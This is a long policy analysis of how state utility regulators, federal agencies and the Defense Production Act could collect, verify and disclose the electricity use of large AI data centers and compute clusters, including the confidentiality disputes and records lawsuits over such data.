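Power line cases can reveal more about a site's location. In a case about transmission facilities in Stafford County, another *Final Order* (2025) from the Virginia State Corporation Commission uses only the name "Customer" for the data center that the facilities would serve. But the county and the project are public, and a reader with local land records could probably identify the company.

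### Contracts and connection requests

Georgia's commission gets closer to facility-level information by collecting signed contracts. Under a January 2025 order that Walmart included in the same filing, Georgia Power must submit its complete contract with each new customer of 100 MW or more within 30 days of signing. The commission therefore learns who the customer is and how much capacity it has reserved. It can't tell from the contract how much electricity the site will use. The order does not specify how much of each contract the public can see.

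Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires disclosure even earlier. It tells the state's utility commission to write connection standards for new or expanded loads of at least 75 MW on the main Texas grid, and allows a lower threshold if necessary. Customers must make two disclosures to their utility:

- They must disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one.
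- They must describe their on-site backup generators, which the grid operator may tell them to use in an emergency.

The first disclosure addresses the duplicate requests that FERC worried about in PJM. Neither disclosure records actual consumption, and the law does not require utilities to publish the answers. Senate Bill 6 also requires the commission's approval before a large load can connect behind the meter of certain existing power plants, so some on-site power arrangements must go through a state proceeding.

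A 2023 Texas law requires cryptocurrency miners to register with the state's utility commission if their loads exceed 75 MW and they can reduce a significant part of their demand. The commission asks for each site's location, owner and electricity demand. It adopted its registration rule in November 2024, nine months after EIA withdrew its mining survey. It can fine companies that fail to register up to $25,000 a day. The legislature could extend the requirement to all large data centers, which would give Texas a demand figure for each named site.

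### Meter data and building totals

California probably has the strongest state collection of electricity data. Its Energy Commission forecasts the state's electricity demand and is separate from the commission that sets utilities' rates. Its rules require the largest utilities, including the biggest city-owned ones, to submit billing records and interval meter readings for individual customers. Staff can therefore look up how much grid electricity a named site uses if they can match its accounts to its address.

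The Energy Commission also collects generation data from power plants of 1 MW or more. It could add the hypothetical campus's turbine output to the campus's utility purchases and get the full 100 MW. But it keeps customer-level readings confidential and publishes totals. The rule probably also leaves out Silicon Valley Power, Santa Clara's city-owned utility, which serves one of the state's densest groups of data centers but is much smaller than the utilities in Los Angeles and Sacramento.

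Building benchmarking laws produce data that is less detailed but more public. They require owners of large buildings to report their annual energy use, usually through a free federal online tool, and many cities publish the results by address. New York City's law covers most buildings above 25,000 square feet. When the city passed the law in 2009, it delayed publishing ratings for buildings where data centers, television studios and trading floors took up more than a tenth of the space, because the federal tool could not yet rate them fairly.

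A published benchmarking report can give a measured annual figure for a named site, which none of the tariff orders above provides. The federal tool also counts fuel burned on site, so a report on the hypothetical campus would include its turbines' gas as well as the electricity it buys. In a mixed building such as 60 Hudson Street in Manhattan, though, the total combines the data centers' energy use with that of offices and other tenants. Many of the largest AI campuses are in suburbs or rural counties without a benchmarking law.

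Colorado has a similar statewide law. According to Fitzpatrick, owners of large buildings must report energy data to the Colorado Energy Office and meet efficiency standards, and utilities must give owners the data they need. The office therefore receives energy data for each covered building. An owner whose data center is growing can ask for an adjusted target. The office has a reason to look closely at data centers, because their owners must show that they have already made all cost-effective improvements.

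### Data center laws passed and rejected

The data center laws of 2025 dealt more with costs than with reporting. The table covers some of the main state measures from 2025 and early 2026.

| Measure | Outcome | Main requirement | Measured electricity use for a named site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon POWER Act | Law, 2025 | Separate rates for data centers above 20 MW that buy from investor-owned utilities | Only if the commission asks the utility |
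| California Senate Bill 57 | Law, 2025 | Allows a study of whether data centers raise other customers' costs | Not required |
| California Assembly Bill 93 | Vetoed, 2025 | Data centers would report water use to their water suppliers | No |
| Virginia House Bill 1601 | Vetoed, 2025 | Noise assessments before zoning approval for sites of 100 MW or more | No |
| New Jersey reporting bill | Not law when Governor Phil Murphy left office in January 2026 | Data centers would report energy and water use to the state utility board | Yes, to the board |

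California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 93, objecting to rigid reporting requirements on data centers before the state understood their effects on businesses and consumers. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the state needs data to understand the effects of data centers. Any study under Senate Bill 57 must reach the legislature by January 1, 2027. The commission that sets utility rates can use utility records for it, but the law does not require the study to identify individual sites.

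States have more direct power over operators that want a tax break. Fitzpatrick lists six states that attach green building or other energy conditions to data center incentives. In Illinois, a data center that receives the incentive must certify within two years of opening that it is carbon neutral or meets a green building standard. The state could add annual electricity use to the certificate. An operator could avoid reporting by giving up the tax break, so the condition would work best where the incentive is large.

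### Sites that state rules miss

Commissions' weak authority over city-owned and cooperative utilities matters most in Nebraska, where these utilities serve the whole state, including large Google and Meta data centers. It also affects states with powerful commissions. In the AEP Ohio case, two wholesale suppliers to municipal and cooperative utilities warned in a joint brief that their customers could end up paying for transmission lines built for data centers that never opened, the American Public Power Association reported. The commission replied that this wholesale issue was outside its authority.

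Data centers that generate their own power can avoid both utility metering and oversight by the state utility commission. Fitzpatrick lists Nevada, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah among states that have made it easier for data centers to buy behind-the-meter or off-grid power. Air pollution permits provide some of the missing data, because agencies record the size of the turbines and sometimes require fuel or emissions reports.

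For example, xAI's first data center in Memphis buys power from a city-owned utility that Tennessee's commission does not regulate. By July 2025, federal and local officials had approved 150 MW of grid power and permitted 247 MW of turbine capacity. Both numbers are public, but they show only a possible supply of 397 MW, not how much power the site used.

States are harder to compare because their size thresholds differ. If the hypothetical campus contracted for 70 MW of grid power, it would exceed the thresholds in Ohio and Virginia but fall below those in Texas and Georgia. If it contracted for 100 MW to cover turbine failures, it would meet the threshold in all four states, even though it would use the same amount of electricity.

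Contracted capacity is also easy to mistake for consumption. Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, had 17,000 MW of large loads under contract in August 2026, including a 3,200 MW OpenAI site near Savannah (Lutz 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*). If all those customers ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 149 TWh, more than three-quarters of what Smith and colleagues estimate all American data centers together used in 2024. But some of the sites have not been built, and the OpenAI contract lets the utility call for reductions of up to 1,000 MW.

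The Piedmont Environmental Council (2025), a Virginia conservation group, similarly referred to 47 GW of additional data center "energy demand" in its response to the GS-5 decision. Dominion was reporting about that much data center capacity across all stages of contracting, including projects with only an early engineering agreement. The Virginia State Corporation Commission was more cautious when it set rates for 2026 and 2027, counting data center spending and revenue only for projects with signed service agreements, or with signed or pending construction agreements.

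Ohio's experience supports that caution. A few months after the commission approved the new tariff, AEP Ohio said that requests from data centers had fallen from 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW. The company had conceded during the case that some of the load might not appear.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Utilities argue that they have a duty to protect their customers' information and that disclosure could drive investment away. AEP Ohio used both arguments against a fairly modest proposal in the data center companies' settlement that would have required the utility to post its standard contract forms online. It said posting them could confuse customers, slow down improvements to the contracts and expose confidential information. The confidentiality argument is weak for blank forms but much stronger for signed contracts. Google supported posting the forms because it expected fewer disputes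 and delays.

Developers have a better case for protecting detailed load data. A competitor with a campus's hourly readings could see how quickly the operator was filling the building and might guess when a new compute cluster started running. A signed contract could reveal the price of power, one of a data center's largest costs. A developer still buying land has good reason to hide its name, because sellers would ask for a higher price if they knew who was buying.

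Consumer advocates reply that households may pay for part of a substation built for a 100 MW campus that uses only 40 MW. The Piedmont Environmental Council warned that Virginians could end up subsidizing hundreds of billions of dollars of data center infrastructure. Minimum charges reduce that risk, but the public can't easily tell whether the charges are high enough without comparing each site's reserved capacity with its actual use.

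Protective orders only partly answer this objection. A consumer advocate who has signed one can use a campus's sealed load data to argue for a higher minimum charge, but can't tell the residents who might pay for the substation how little of it the campus uses. Those residents have to trust the commission's judgment without seeing the evidence.

A commission could order utilities to publish each large site's contracted capacity and its peak demand for the previous year, while keeping more sensitive information (prices, hourly readings and unannounced projects) under seal. Operators would still object that the figures showed rivals how full their buildings were, but delaying publication by one or two years would reduce that concern. The figures for the campus that reserved 100 MW and peaked at 40 MW would show its neighbors that 60 MW had gone unused.

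## Could Defense Production Act reporting be extended to electricity use?

The Defense Production Act probably allows the federal government to demand monthly electricity figures for large AI clusters if the purpose is to study what American industry could supply for national defense. A permanent reporting system designed to check what AI developers declare would be easier to challenge in court. In 2024 the government used the act to make companies report their largest clusters, but the order requiring those reports did not mention electricity use. Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

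### What the 2023 order required

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two sets of reports (Federal Register, 2023).

The first came from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose AI models with possible military or criminal uses. They had to report regularly on their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

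The second came from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied to individuals and other organizations as well as companies, so a university with a large enough cluster would have had to report it.

The order told Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough, and set interim thresholds until it did:

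- A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
- A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second took about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, with 16-bit numbers. It took about half as many with 8-bit numbers, because each chip can do about twice as many operations in that format. The order did not specify a format. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take 29 days.

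If the AI developer's cluster at the hypothetical 100 MW campus had met the threshold, the developer would have reported the cluster's address and computing power, because it possesses the chips. The operator, which only supplies space and power, probably would not have had to report, and the utility certainly would not. Commerce would have learned the cluster's computing capacity but not its actual use, and would have had no outside record to check the developer's figure against. A developer that split its chips between two data centers might also have avoided reporting.

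The same section required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained large models. That requirement relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so it is weak evidence of what the Defense Production Act allows.

### A pilot survey and an unfinished rule

The White House announced on January 29, 2024 that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, particularly about their safety tests, and to disclose large computing clusters. Commerce later called this a pilot survey. It does not appear to have published the answers, the companies' names or the number of clusters reported, so outsiders can't tell how complete the answers were.

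In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industrial surveys, proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would notify BIS if it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and BIS expected no more than about 15 companies to qualify at first. Its list of topics did not mention electricity, though it included a broad category for other information about safety, reliability and national security risks.

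President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under the order. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*.

Revoking Biden's order canceled Commerce's instructions but not its power to collect information. That power comes from the act, and a 2012 executive order delegates it to the agencies that carry out the act. Commerce could therefore start a new survey of clusters without the order being revived, although it is unlikely to try without White House support.

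### What section 705 lets the government demand

BIS based its proposal on section 705 of the act (50 U.S.C. 4555), which lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. The president can also require reports, tell companies which records to keep, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. Commerce could use the recordkeeping power to stop an AI developer from deleting its server logs.

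Section 705 has no size test, so a small data center could not avoid reporting by arguing that it is not a "major" energy consumer. The act also defines "person" to include state and local governments, so Commerce could question the city-owned utility that serves xAI's first Memphis data center, even though FERC can't order that utility to file reports.

The government may ask for information under this section only if it is "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the act, although the president has discretion to judge this. In 2003, Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The government can use the power without a war or a declared emergency.

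Before requesting data, the government must also define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and be sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate and authoritative data. EIA's proposed data center survey would not necessarily block a Commerce survey, because EIA's confidentiality pledge would prevent Commerce from using any site's answers to check a declaration. EIA also plans to collect data once a year, for whole sites rather than individual clusters. But if FERC or a grid operator began collecting monthly figures for the same sites, Commerce would have to explain why it couldn't use them.

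BIS and its predecessors have used this power for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding, space and semiconductors. Some surveys reached well beyond weapons makers. In 2011, Commerce reportedly made telecommunications companies list the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks. According to Newsroom America, BIS and the Department of Defense announced a survey in November 2026 that would ask about 500 manufacturing organizations what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. Most of these surveys are one-time studies of a single industry, so the quarterly AI reports would have been unusual.

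A person who willfully refuses to answer commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. That maximum is less than EIA's maximum for a single day, although a general federal sentencing law may raise the $10,000 limit to $200,000 for a company. For a large company, the more likely threat is a court order to comply, enforced by punishment for contempt.

Companies can ask for confidential treatment. The government then can't publish or disclose their answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Unlike EIA's pledge, the rule does not limit the government to using the answers for statistical purposes, so Commerce could compare a developer's electricity figures with its declaration and demand an explanation.

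### Is the act still in force?

Most of the act is in force in early December 2026, but Congress has always given it an expiry date and has lately extended it by only a few months at a time. Most of the government's powers under the act expired on September 30, 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress restored them about six weeks later, with a new expiry date of January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense authorization law then moved the date to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in February.

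The latest extension was part of H.R. 6500, a temporary spending law. President Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 changed the expiry date in the U.S. Code to December 11, 2026.

Section 705 is not among the four sections of the act that never expire, but it lets the president collect information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Commerce could cite those words to keep collecting information after December 11. A company would answer that the expiry clause ends section 705 itself, including the extra two years. Even if the power survived, Commerce would have to show that the information helped to administer an act that had mostly expired. It could argue this for work already under way, such as checking compliance with an earlier order, but a new survey of AI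 clusters would be hard to defend.

A lapse would not excuse earlier violations. A company that willfully ignored a valid demand in November 2026 could still face prosecution in 2027.

No new survey of ten or more companies could get OMB's approval by December 11, so asking about electricity use depends on Congress extending the act. One bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it until September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but that the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it. Congress could still keep section 705 in force with another short extension.

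H.R. 7688 would also let the president use the act to move government orders to the front of a company's queue only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would not directly apply to industrial surveys. But outside such an emergency, Commerce could no longer say that it needed electricity data to decide which orders should come first.

### What an electricity question could ask

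Biden's order would provide the list of clusters, if the government revived its reporting duty. An electricity question could then ask three parties about each declared cluster:

| Who answers | What they report |
|---|---|
| The company that holds the cluster | The site's address and operator, the MWh its computers used each month, and the dates when it added or removed large numbers of chips |
| The data center operator | The whole site's MWh each month, divided into purchased and on-site power, its highest hourly demand, and the utility account numbers |
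| The utility | The MWh delivered to those accounts each month, and their highest hourly demand |

The companies could file once a quarter, giving three monthly figures each time. This would fit the schedule BIS proposed in 2024 and avoid the special justification that OMB requires for more frequent reports.

The developer's computers at the hypothetical campus average 60 MW, so the developer would report 43,200 MWh for a 30-day month. The operator would report 72,000 MWh for the whole site, including 21,600 MWh from the turbines, and the utility would report the other 50,400 MWh. The bank's computers would account for 14,400 MWh of the site's total, and cooling and other overhead for another 14,400 MWh.

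If the developer reported only 30,000 MWh, the operator's total would leave 13,200 MWh unexplained. The site's power usage effectiveness would appear to be 1.62 instead of 1.25. Commerce could then ask for the rack meter readings. Without the operator's answer, Commerce would have only the developer's figure and a utility reading that covers three kinds of use and leaves out the turbines.

A utility may not know that one of its accounts serves a declared cluster, so Commerce might reveal confidential information by asking about that account. Commerce could instead require the operator to send certified copies of its utility bills. This would need no new procedure, because the act already lets companies supply sworn copies of their records. But the evidence would be somewhat less independent, since the bills would come from the operator. Commerce could get them directly from the utility by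 asking about every account above a certain size, without saying which ones interested it.

### How well does the text support it?

Commerce's best argument is that computing is part of the industrial base. The act defines that base as domestic sources that supply, or could reasonably be expected to supply, materials or services for national defense in peacetime, an emergency or war. A company that rents computing power to the military clearly fits. A company with only commercial customers may fit too, if the military could use its cluster in a crisis.

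Electricity belongs in such a study because it can limit how much computing the country has. A developer might declare enough chips for a large training run but have power for only half of them. Monthly use and peak demand would help show how much of the declared capacity is running and how much more power the clusters would need in an emergency.

The act also designates energy as a strategic and critical material, in a section added in 1980 (U.S. Code, 2023). Its definition of national defense covers programs for energy production and construction, as well as critical infrastructure protection. Its statement of policy favors renewable power, which Farber (2026) discusses in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*.

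Congress specified that the 1980 designation gives the president no new power to allocate or price electricity or other forms of energy, so Commerce couldn't cite it to ration a cluster's power. This limit does not mention collecting information, so Commerce could still argue that the government needs to measure a strategic material. An operator would reply that Congress was worried about energy supply, not about how a customer uses electricity.

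Two recent presidential decisions help Commerce counter that reply. In April 2026, Trump determined that natural gas transmission, processing and storage capacity was essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October he went further and officially found that shortfalls in energy production put national defense at risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). A government that subsidizes new supply under the act needs some idea of demand, and data centers account for much of the expected growth in electricity use. But both decisions are mainly about fuels, so they would better support a question about the gas burned in a data center campus's turbines than one about its servers.

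The Energy Department may also be able to ask companies about their electricity use under the act. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a 1974 executive order delegated the president's functions under the act relating to the "production, conservation, use, control, distribution, and allocation of energy". Those functions now belong to the Secretary of Energy. The order shows that the government has long believed the act covers energy use, though an executive order can't expand the act. The department would have to keep such a survey separate from EIA's, or the confidentiality pledge would stop Commerce from using the answers.

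### Regulation by survey

Opponents of Biden's order argued that Congress wrote the act to help the government get goods made, not to supervise companies in peacetime. Congress passed it in September 1950 for the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for purposes as varied as making missiles and speeding up deliveries of baby formula. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes both parties for stretching the meaning of national defense to turn the act into a general tool of economic intervention. That objection would also apply to requiring monthly electricity reports from companies that may never sell anything to the military.

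The statute's text contradicts part of this objection. Congress included peacetime in its definition of the industrial base, and section 705 lets the president require reports as well as conduct investigations. Requiring a business to answer a question also interferes with it much less than ordering it to fill a government contract first.

The government's purpose is more of a problem. Commerce would be studying the industrial base if it collected electricity data to learn how much computing the country could mobilize. Using the data to catch developers that understate the size of their clusters would be closer to regulating AI, which the act does not mention.

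Commerce could reply that section 705 covers information needed to enforce the act's own regulations. If it had a valid rule requiring developers to report their clusters, it could ask for electricity records to check those reports. But no such rule exists now, and a court that thought Commerce had no right to ask about clusters would not let it ask for electricity records to enforce that reporting.

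### How close are these companies to defense production?

The utility's connection to national defense is easier to show than the AI developer's, because the act names energy production but not AI. A utility also supplies defense factories and military bases from the same network as its other customers. The utility could still object that one customer's monthly bill reveals little about national defense.

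How easily a developer could deny a connection to defense depends largely on what its cluster is used for. A company training models for military use would have difficulty doing so, but one whose cluster only recommends videos could argue that its electricity use has no more to do with defense than a shopping mall's. Commerce could reply that chips bought for one purpose can be used for another, so it needs to count all large clusters to know what would be available in a war. That is a good reason to ask about computing capacity and peak power, but a weaker one to ask for new monthly figures indefinitely, since the military would not usually need to know that a commercial cluster was busier in June than in May.

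Commerce would have a stronger case if it started with a single study. It could ask the holders of large clusters for their monthly electricity use over the past 24 months and each site's maximum supply. If 15 companies had five clusters each, they would report 1,800 monthly figures, which is little work for companies that already keep meter records. Commerce would have little basis for requiring regular reports unless the results showed that clusters' electricity use changes quickly enough to justify them.

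### How much power did Congress delegate?

Companies would probably also invoke *West Virginia v. EPA*, the 2022 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance without clear approval from Congress. They could point out that the 1950 law does not mention AI, and that Congress has considered bills on data center reporting but has not passed one requiring monthly figures for each cluster.

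The government would have a fairly good defense of such a requirement, because it would only be asking for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency with authority to demand reports may use them to check whether companies are obeying the law, as long as the request is reasonably relevant and not too vague. Section 705 also lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate". Even *Loper Bright*, which limited courts' deference to agencies, recognized that Congress can use words such as "appropriate" to give an agency some flexibility.

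The legal case for extending reporting to electricity use weakens as more government decisions depend on the reports. A study that only informs the Pentagon requires little of companies beyond paperwork. If Commerce used the figures to decide who could buy more chips or train a larger model, a court could reasonably see the survey as part of a licensing system that Congress never approved. Commerce would be wise to write down its defense purpose before sending the questions, because section 705 requires it and a judge would look for it.

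### Commitments by AI companies

In March 2026, the technology companies pledged to the White House that they would supply their own power. Monthly figures that separate purchased from on-site power would help officials check whether the companies were doing so, but the pledge gives the government no new legal authority to collect those figures. The public might not see the data, because companies could ask Commerce to keep it confidential.

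The companies could also report their clusters' electricity use voluntarily. One of the act's permanent sections (50 U.S.C. 4558) lets the government set up voluntary agreements with industry to prepare for threats to national defense, and gives participants some protection from antitrust law. That section would remain available after December 11 even if section 705 expired. Under such an agreement, the largest developers could adopt the same monthly form and authorize their utilities to confirm the figures. But a developer hiding a cluster would have good reason not to join.

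## Who else could see the data once a government holds it?

A federal agency can usually keep a data center's annual electricity use from the public if the operator treats the figure as confidential. State laws vary, so the same request might succeed in Colorado but fail in Texas. No court appears to have decided whether the public may see a named data center's metered electricity use. The closest cases are about water use and forecasts of electricity demand.

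### A request to a federal agency

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an agency held data on how much electricity the hypothetical 100 MW campus used last year, a reporter could request it.

If EIA collects the proposed data center survey under the CIPSEA pledge, as planned, the reporter's request for the campus's answers will fail. FOIA's Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute specifically protects, as CIPSEA does. The confidentiality clause in section 705 of the Defense Production Act would probably qualify too if Commerce collected the figure. FERC and the Department of Energy can also withhold details of vulnerable grid equipment as critical electric infrastructure information, but one site's annual total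 would seldom qualify.

An agency without that kind of protection would probably rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. FERC would be in this position if it ordered the utility to report the 613,200 MWh it delivers to the campus each year.

Until 2019, courts usually required agencies to release information that the government had forced a company to provide, unless release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments each year. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains that a grocery trade association took over the case when the department decided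 not to appeal an order to release the figures.

The association won six to three. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. A data center's annual electricity use resembles a store's annual food stamp sales, so the decision makes the electricity figure easier to withhold.

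Exemption 4 would not protect every operator. Meta, for example, has published the annual electricity use of individual data centers in its sustainability data, so it would struggle to claim that those figures are confidential. EIA tells utilities that it will publish their answers to most of Form 861, so they have no assurance of privacy for those answers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that sells power directly to some large customers, might have to release its own meter readings because it did not obtain them from anyone else.

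Since 2016, an agency withholding data under an exemption must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York decided that Exemption 4 protects a company's commercial and financial interests. An agency may therefore still have to explain how a competitor could use the data, although the harm apparently no longer has to be substantial.

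### How an operator can block release

Before releasing a figure that may be confidential, a federal agency normally has to notify the company that submitted it and consider any objections. If the utility submitted the campus's figure, FERC would notify the utility. The operator might learn of the request only if its contract required the utility to pass on the notice, and the AI developer might never hear about it.

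A company that objects can sue to stop the release. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not require them to, and that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act. But a company can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release information if that would violate the act.

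Courts generally read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4. So if an agency accepts that the campus's figure is confidential, it can't publish the figure just because the public would find it useful. A regulator that wants to publish each site's electricity use needs a statute, or a properly adopted rule based on one, that authorizes publication. It should also tell companies, before they report, that it plans to publish the data.

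Constitutional privacy law adds little protection for the operator, because the Fourth Amendment mainly limits how the government can demand business records, not whether it can later release them.

A company is much less likely to stop publication once a newspaper has the documents. In September 2026, Entergy Arkansas sued two newspapers over the terms of its contract to supply a Google data center. A resident had obtained the documents through a records request, and Entergy said the state utility commission had released them by mistake. According to Axios' *Entergy loses bid to block Google deal reporting* (2026), a federal judge accepted that the documents might include trade secrets but cited the First Amendment in refusing to stop the newspapers from publishing them. The judge had not yet considered Entergy's request for a preliminary injunction.

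### What a competitor could learn

Operators that oppose disclosure argue that electricity use reveals a site's capacity, costs and customers. That argument is much more convincing for hourly readings than for an annual total.

| Figure released | Capacity | Costs | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual total | Average load, but not the peak | A rough power bill, if the price is known | Very little at a shared site |
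| Monthly totals | When the load grew, and roughly by how much | Seasonal changes in the power bill | Possibly the month a large tenant arrived |
| Hourly readings | Peak load, and how quickly new equipment started running | Whether the site cuts its use when power is expensive | Possibly a tenant's name, if changes match its public outages |

A competitor could calculate from an annual total of 876,000 MWh that the campus averages 100 MW, but not that the AI developer's computers use 60 MW and the bank's use 20 MW. It would also have to guess the price of power, which large customers often keep confidential. The electricity from the utility would cost $36.8 million at $60 per MWh but $42.9 million at $70.

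Suppose the developer adds 10 MW of chips on September 1. With cooling and other overhead, the campus's load rises by 12.5 MW. That adds 9,000 MWh, or 12.5 percent, to September's total, an increase a competitor would easily notice. It adds only 36,600 MWh, or about 4 percent, to the year's total, which could equally come from a hot summer or growth at the bank. An annual total would reveal more if the campus had only one tenant, because it would then reflect only that company's business.

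Competitors can also learn a lot from existing sources. Air permits list backup generators and turbines. Oregon's public broadcaster modeled the pollution from a cluster of large data centers, as Ehrlich (2026) explains in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*. Falkenberg (2026), a presentation by the power utility in The Dalles, Oregon, describes the transmission lines and substations built for data centers there and reproduces county tax records that value the property of Design LLC, a Google subsidiary, at $2.3 billion. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment.

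These sources mostly show how large a site is, so competitors who saw a measured annual electricity total would still learn something new about how heavily the operator uses the site.

### Google's water use in The Dalles

The best-documented dispute over disclosing a data center's consumption took place in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 15,000 people where Google has a large campus. On September 24, 2021, the newspaper *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water it had supplied to Design LLC in 2020. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret.

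Oregon's public records law protects trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. A trade secret must be commercially valuable information that few people in a business know and that gives it an advantage over competitors, according to *City Claims Google's Water Use Is A Trade Secret* (Berry and Heaven, 2021). The city argued that Google's water use met this definition. The newspaper replied that Google's water use in other states was already public. It also said residents had a right to the figure because the city planned a $28.5 million expansion of its water system, paid for by Google, to supply new data centers.

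The county's district attorney, who reviews such refusals, ruled on October 15 that water use was not a trade secret and ordered the city to release the data. Two weeks later the city sued the newspaper and its reporter, Mike Rogoway, to block the order. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills, so the city had little financial reason to comply. The council was due to vote on the water agreement on November 8, long before a court could rule.

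According to KNKX (2022), the mayor later said Google had feared that competitors would learn how it cooled its servers. Google changed its mind, and the city settled in December 2022, almost 15 months after the request. Under the settlement attached to Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), the city had to release a single total for each year from 2012 to 2021 and pay $53,173 toward the newspaper's legal costs. The city could still argue in future that individual meter readings were exempt.

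Google's Oregon data centers used 355.1 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of their host city's consumption and up from 279.8 million gallons the year before (Moss, 2022, *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use*). Google also said it would stop claiming that water use at any of its American data centers was a trade secret.

Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether a data center's consumption can be a trade secret. A request for electricity data in The Dalles might be harder to win than one for water data. A public utility district supplies the power there, and Oregon separately exempts identifiable information about such districts' customers. The district could argue that this covers a company's electricity use. The equivalent exemption for water customers is mostly limited to names, contact details and identity numbers.

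### Disputes over electricity records

Two Colorado decisions from January 2026 would help someone asking for electricity data. Business Insider had asked Denver Water and Colorado Springs for the water use of several business addresses. Both refused, citing an exemption for utility customers' personal financial information. Colorado Springs argued that anyone could calculate a customer's bill by multiplying water use by the published price. As Roberts reports in *Judges in Denver and El Paso County order disclosure*, the judge in that case replied that the price of water is not personal financial information, and a second judge ordered Denver Water to release its figures too. Eight other Colorado utilities had released the same records without a lawsuit.

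The same reasoning would apply to an electricity bill, and Colorado Springs also runs an electric utility. But both decisions came from trial courts, so other judges do not have to follow them.

A Wisconsin lawsuit over electricity data had not produced a ruling by May 2026. Midwest Environmental Advocates, a nonprofit law firm, asked the state utility commission for the expected loads of two data centers. The commission released a 1,300 MW figure for a site in Port Washington but withheld the figure for Meta's site in Beaver Dam as a trade secret, according to the firm's *Complaint Filed after Public Service Commission Denies Records Request, Claims Confidentiality*. The firm sued in December 2025, arguing that energy data are not a trade secret (Schulz (2025), in *Group sues PSC over Meta data center energy records*).

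While the suit was pending, the commission asked the local utility to refile its contract with fewer redactions. The new version showed that Meta would receive 220 MW, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *With Sharp Criticism, Regulators Approve Electric Rates For Facebook-Meta Data Center* (2026). The release of both figures weakens the claim that expected load must stay secret. Expected load is arguably more sensitive than last year's consumption, because it shows what a company plans to build.

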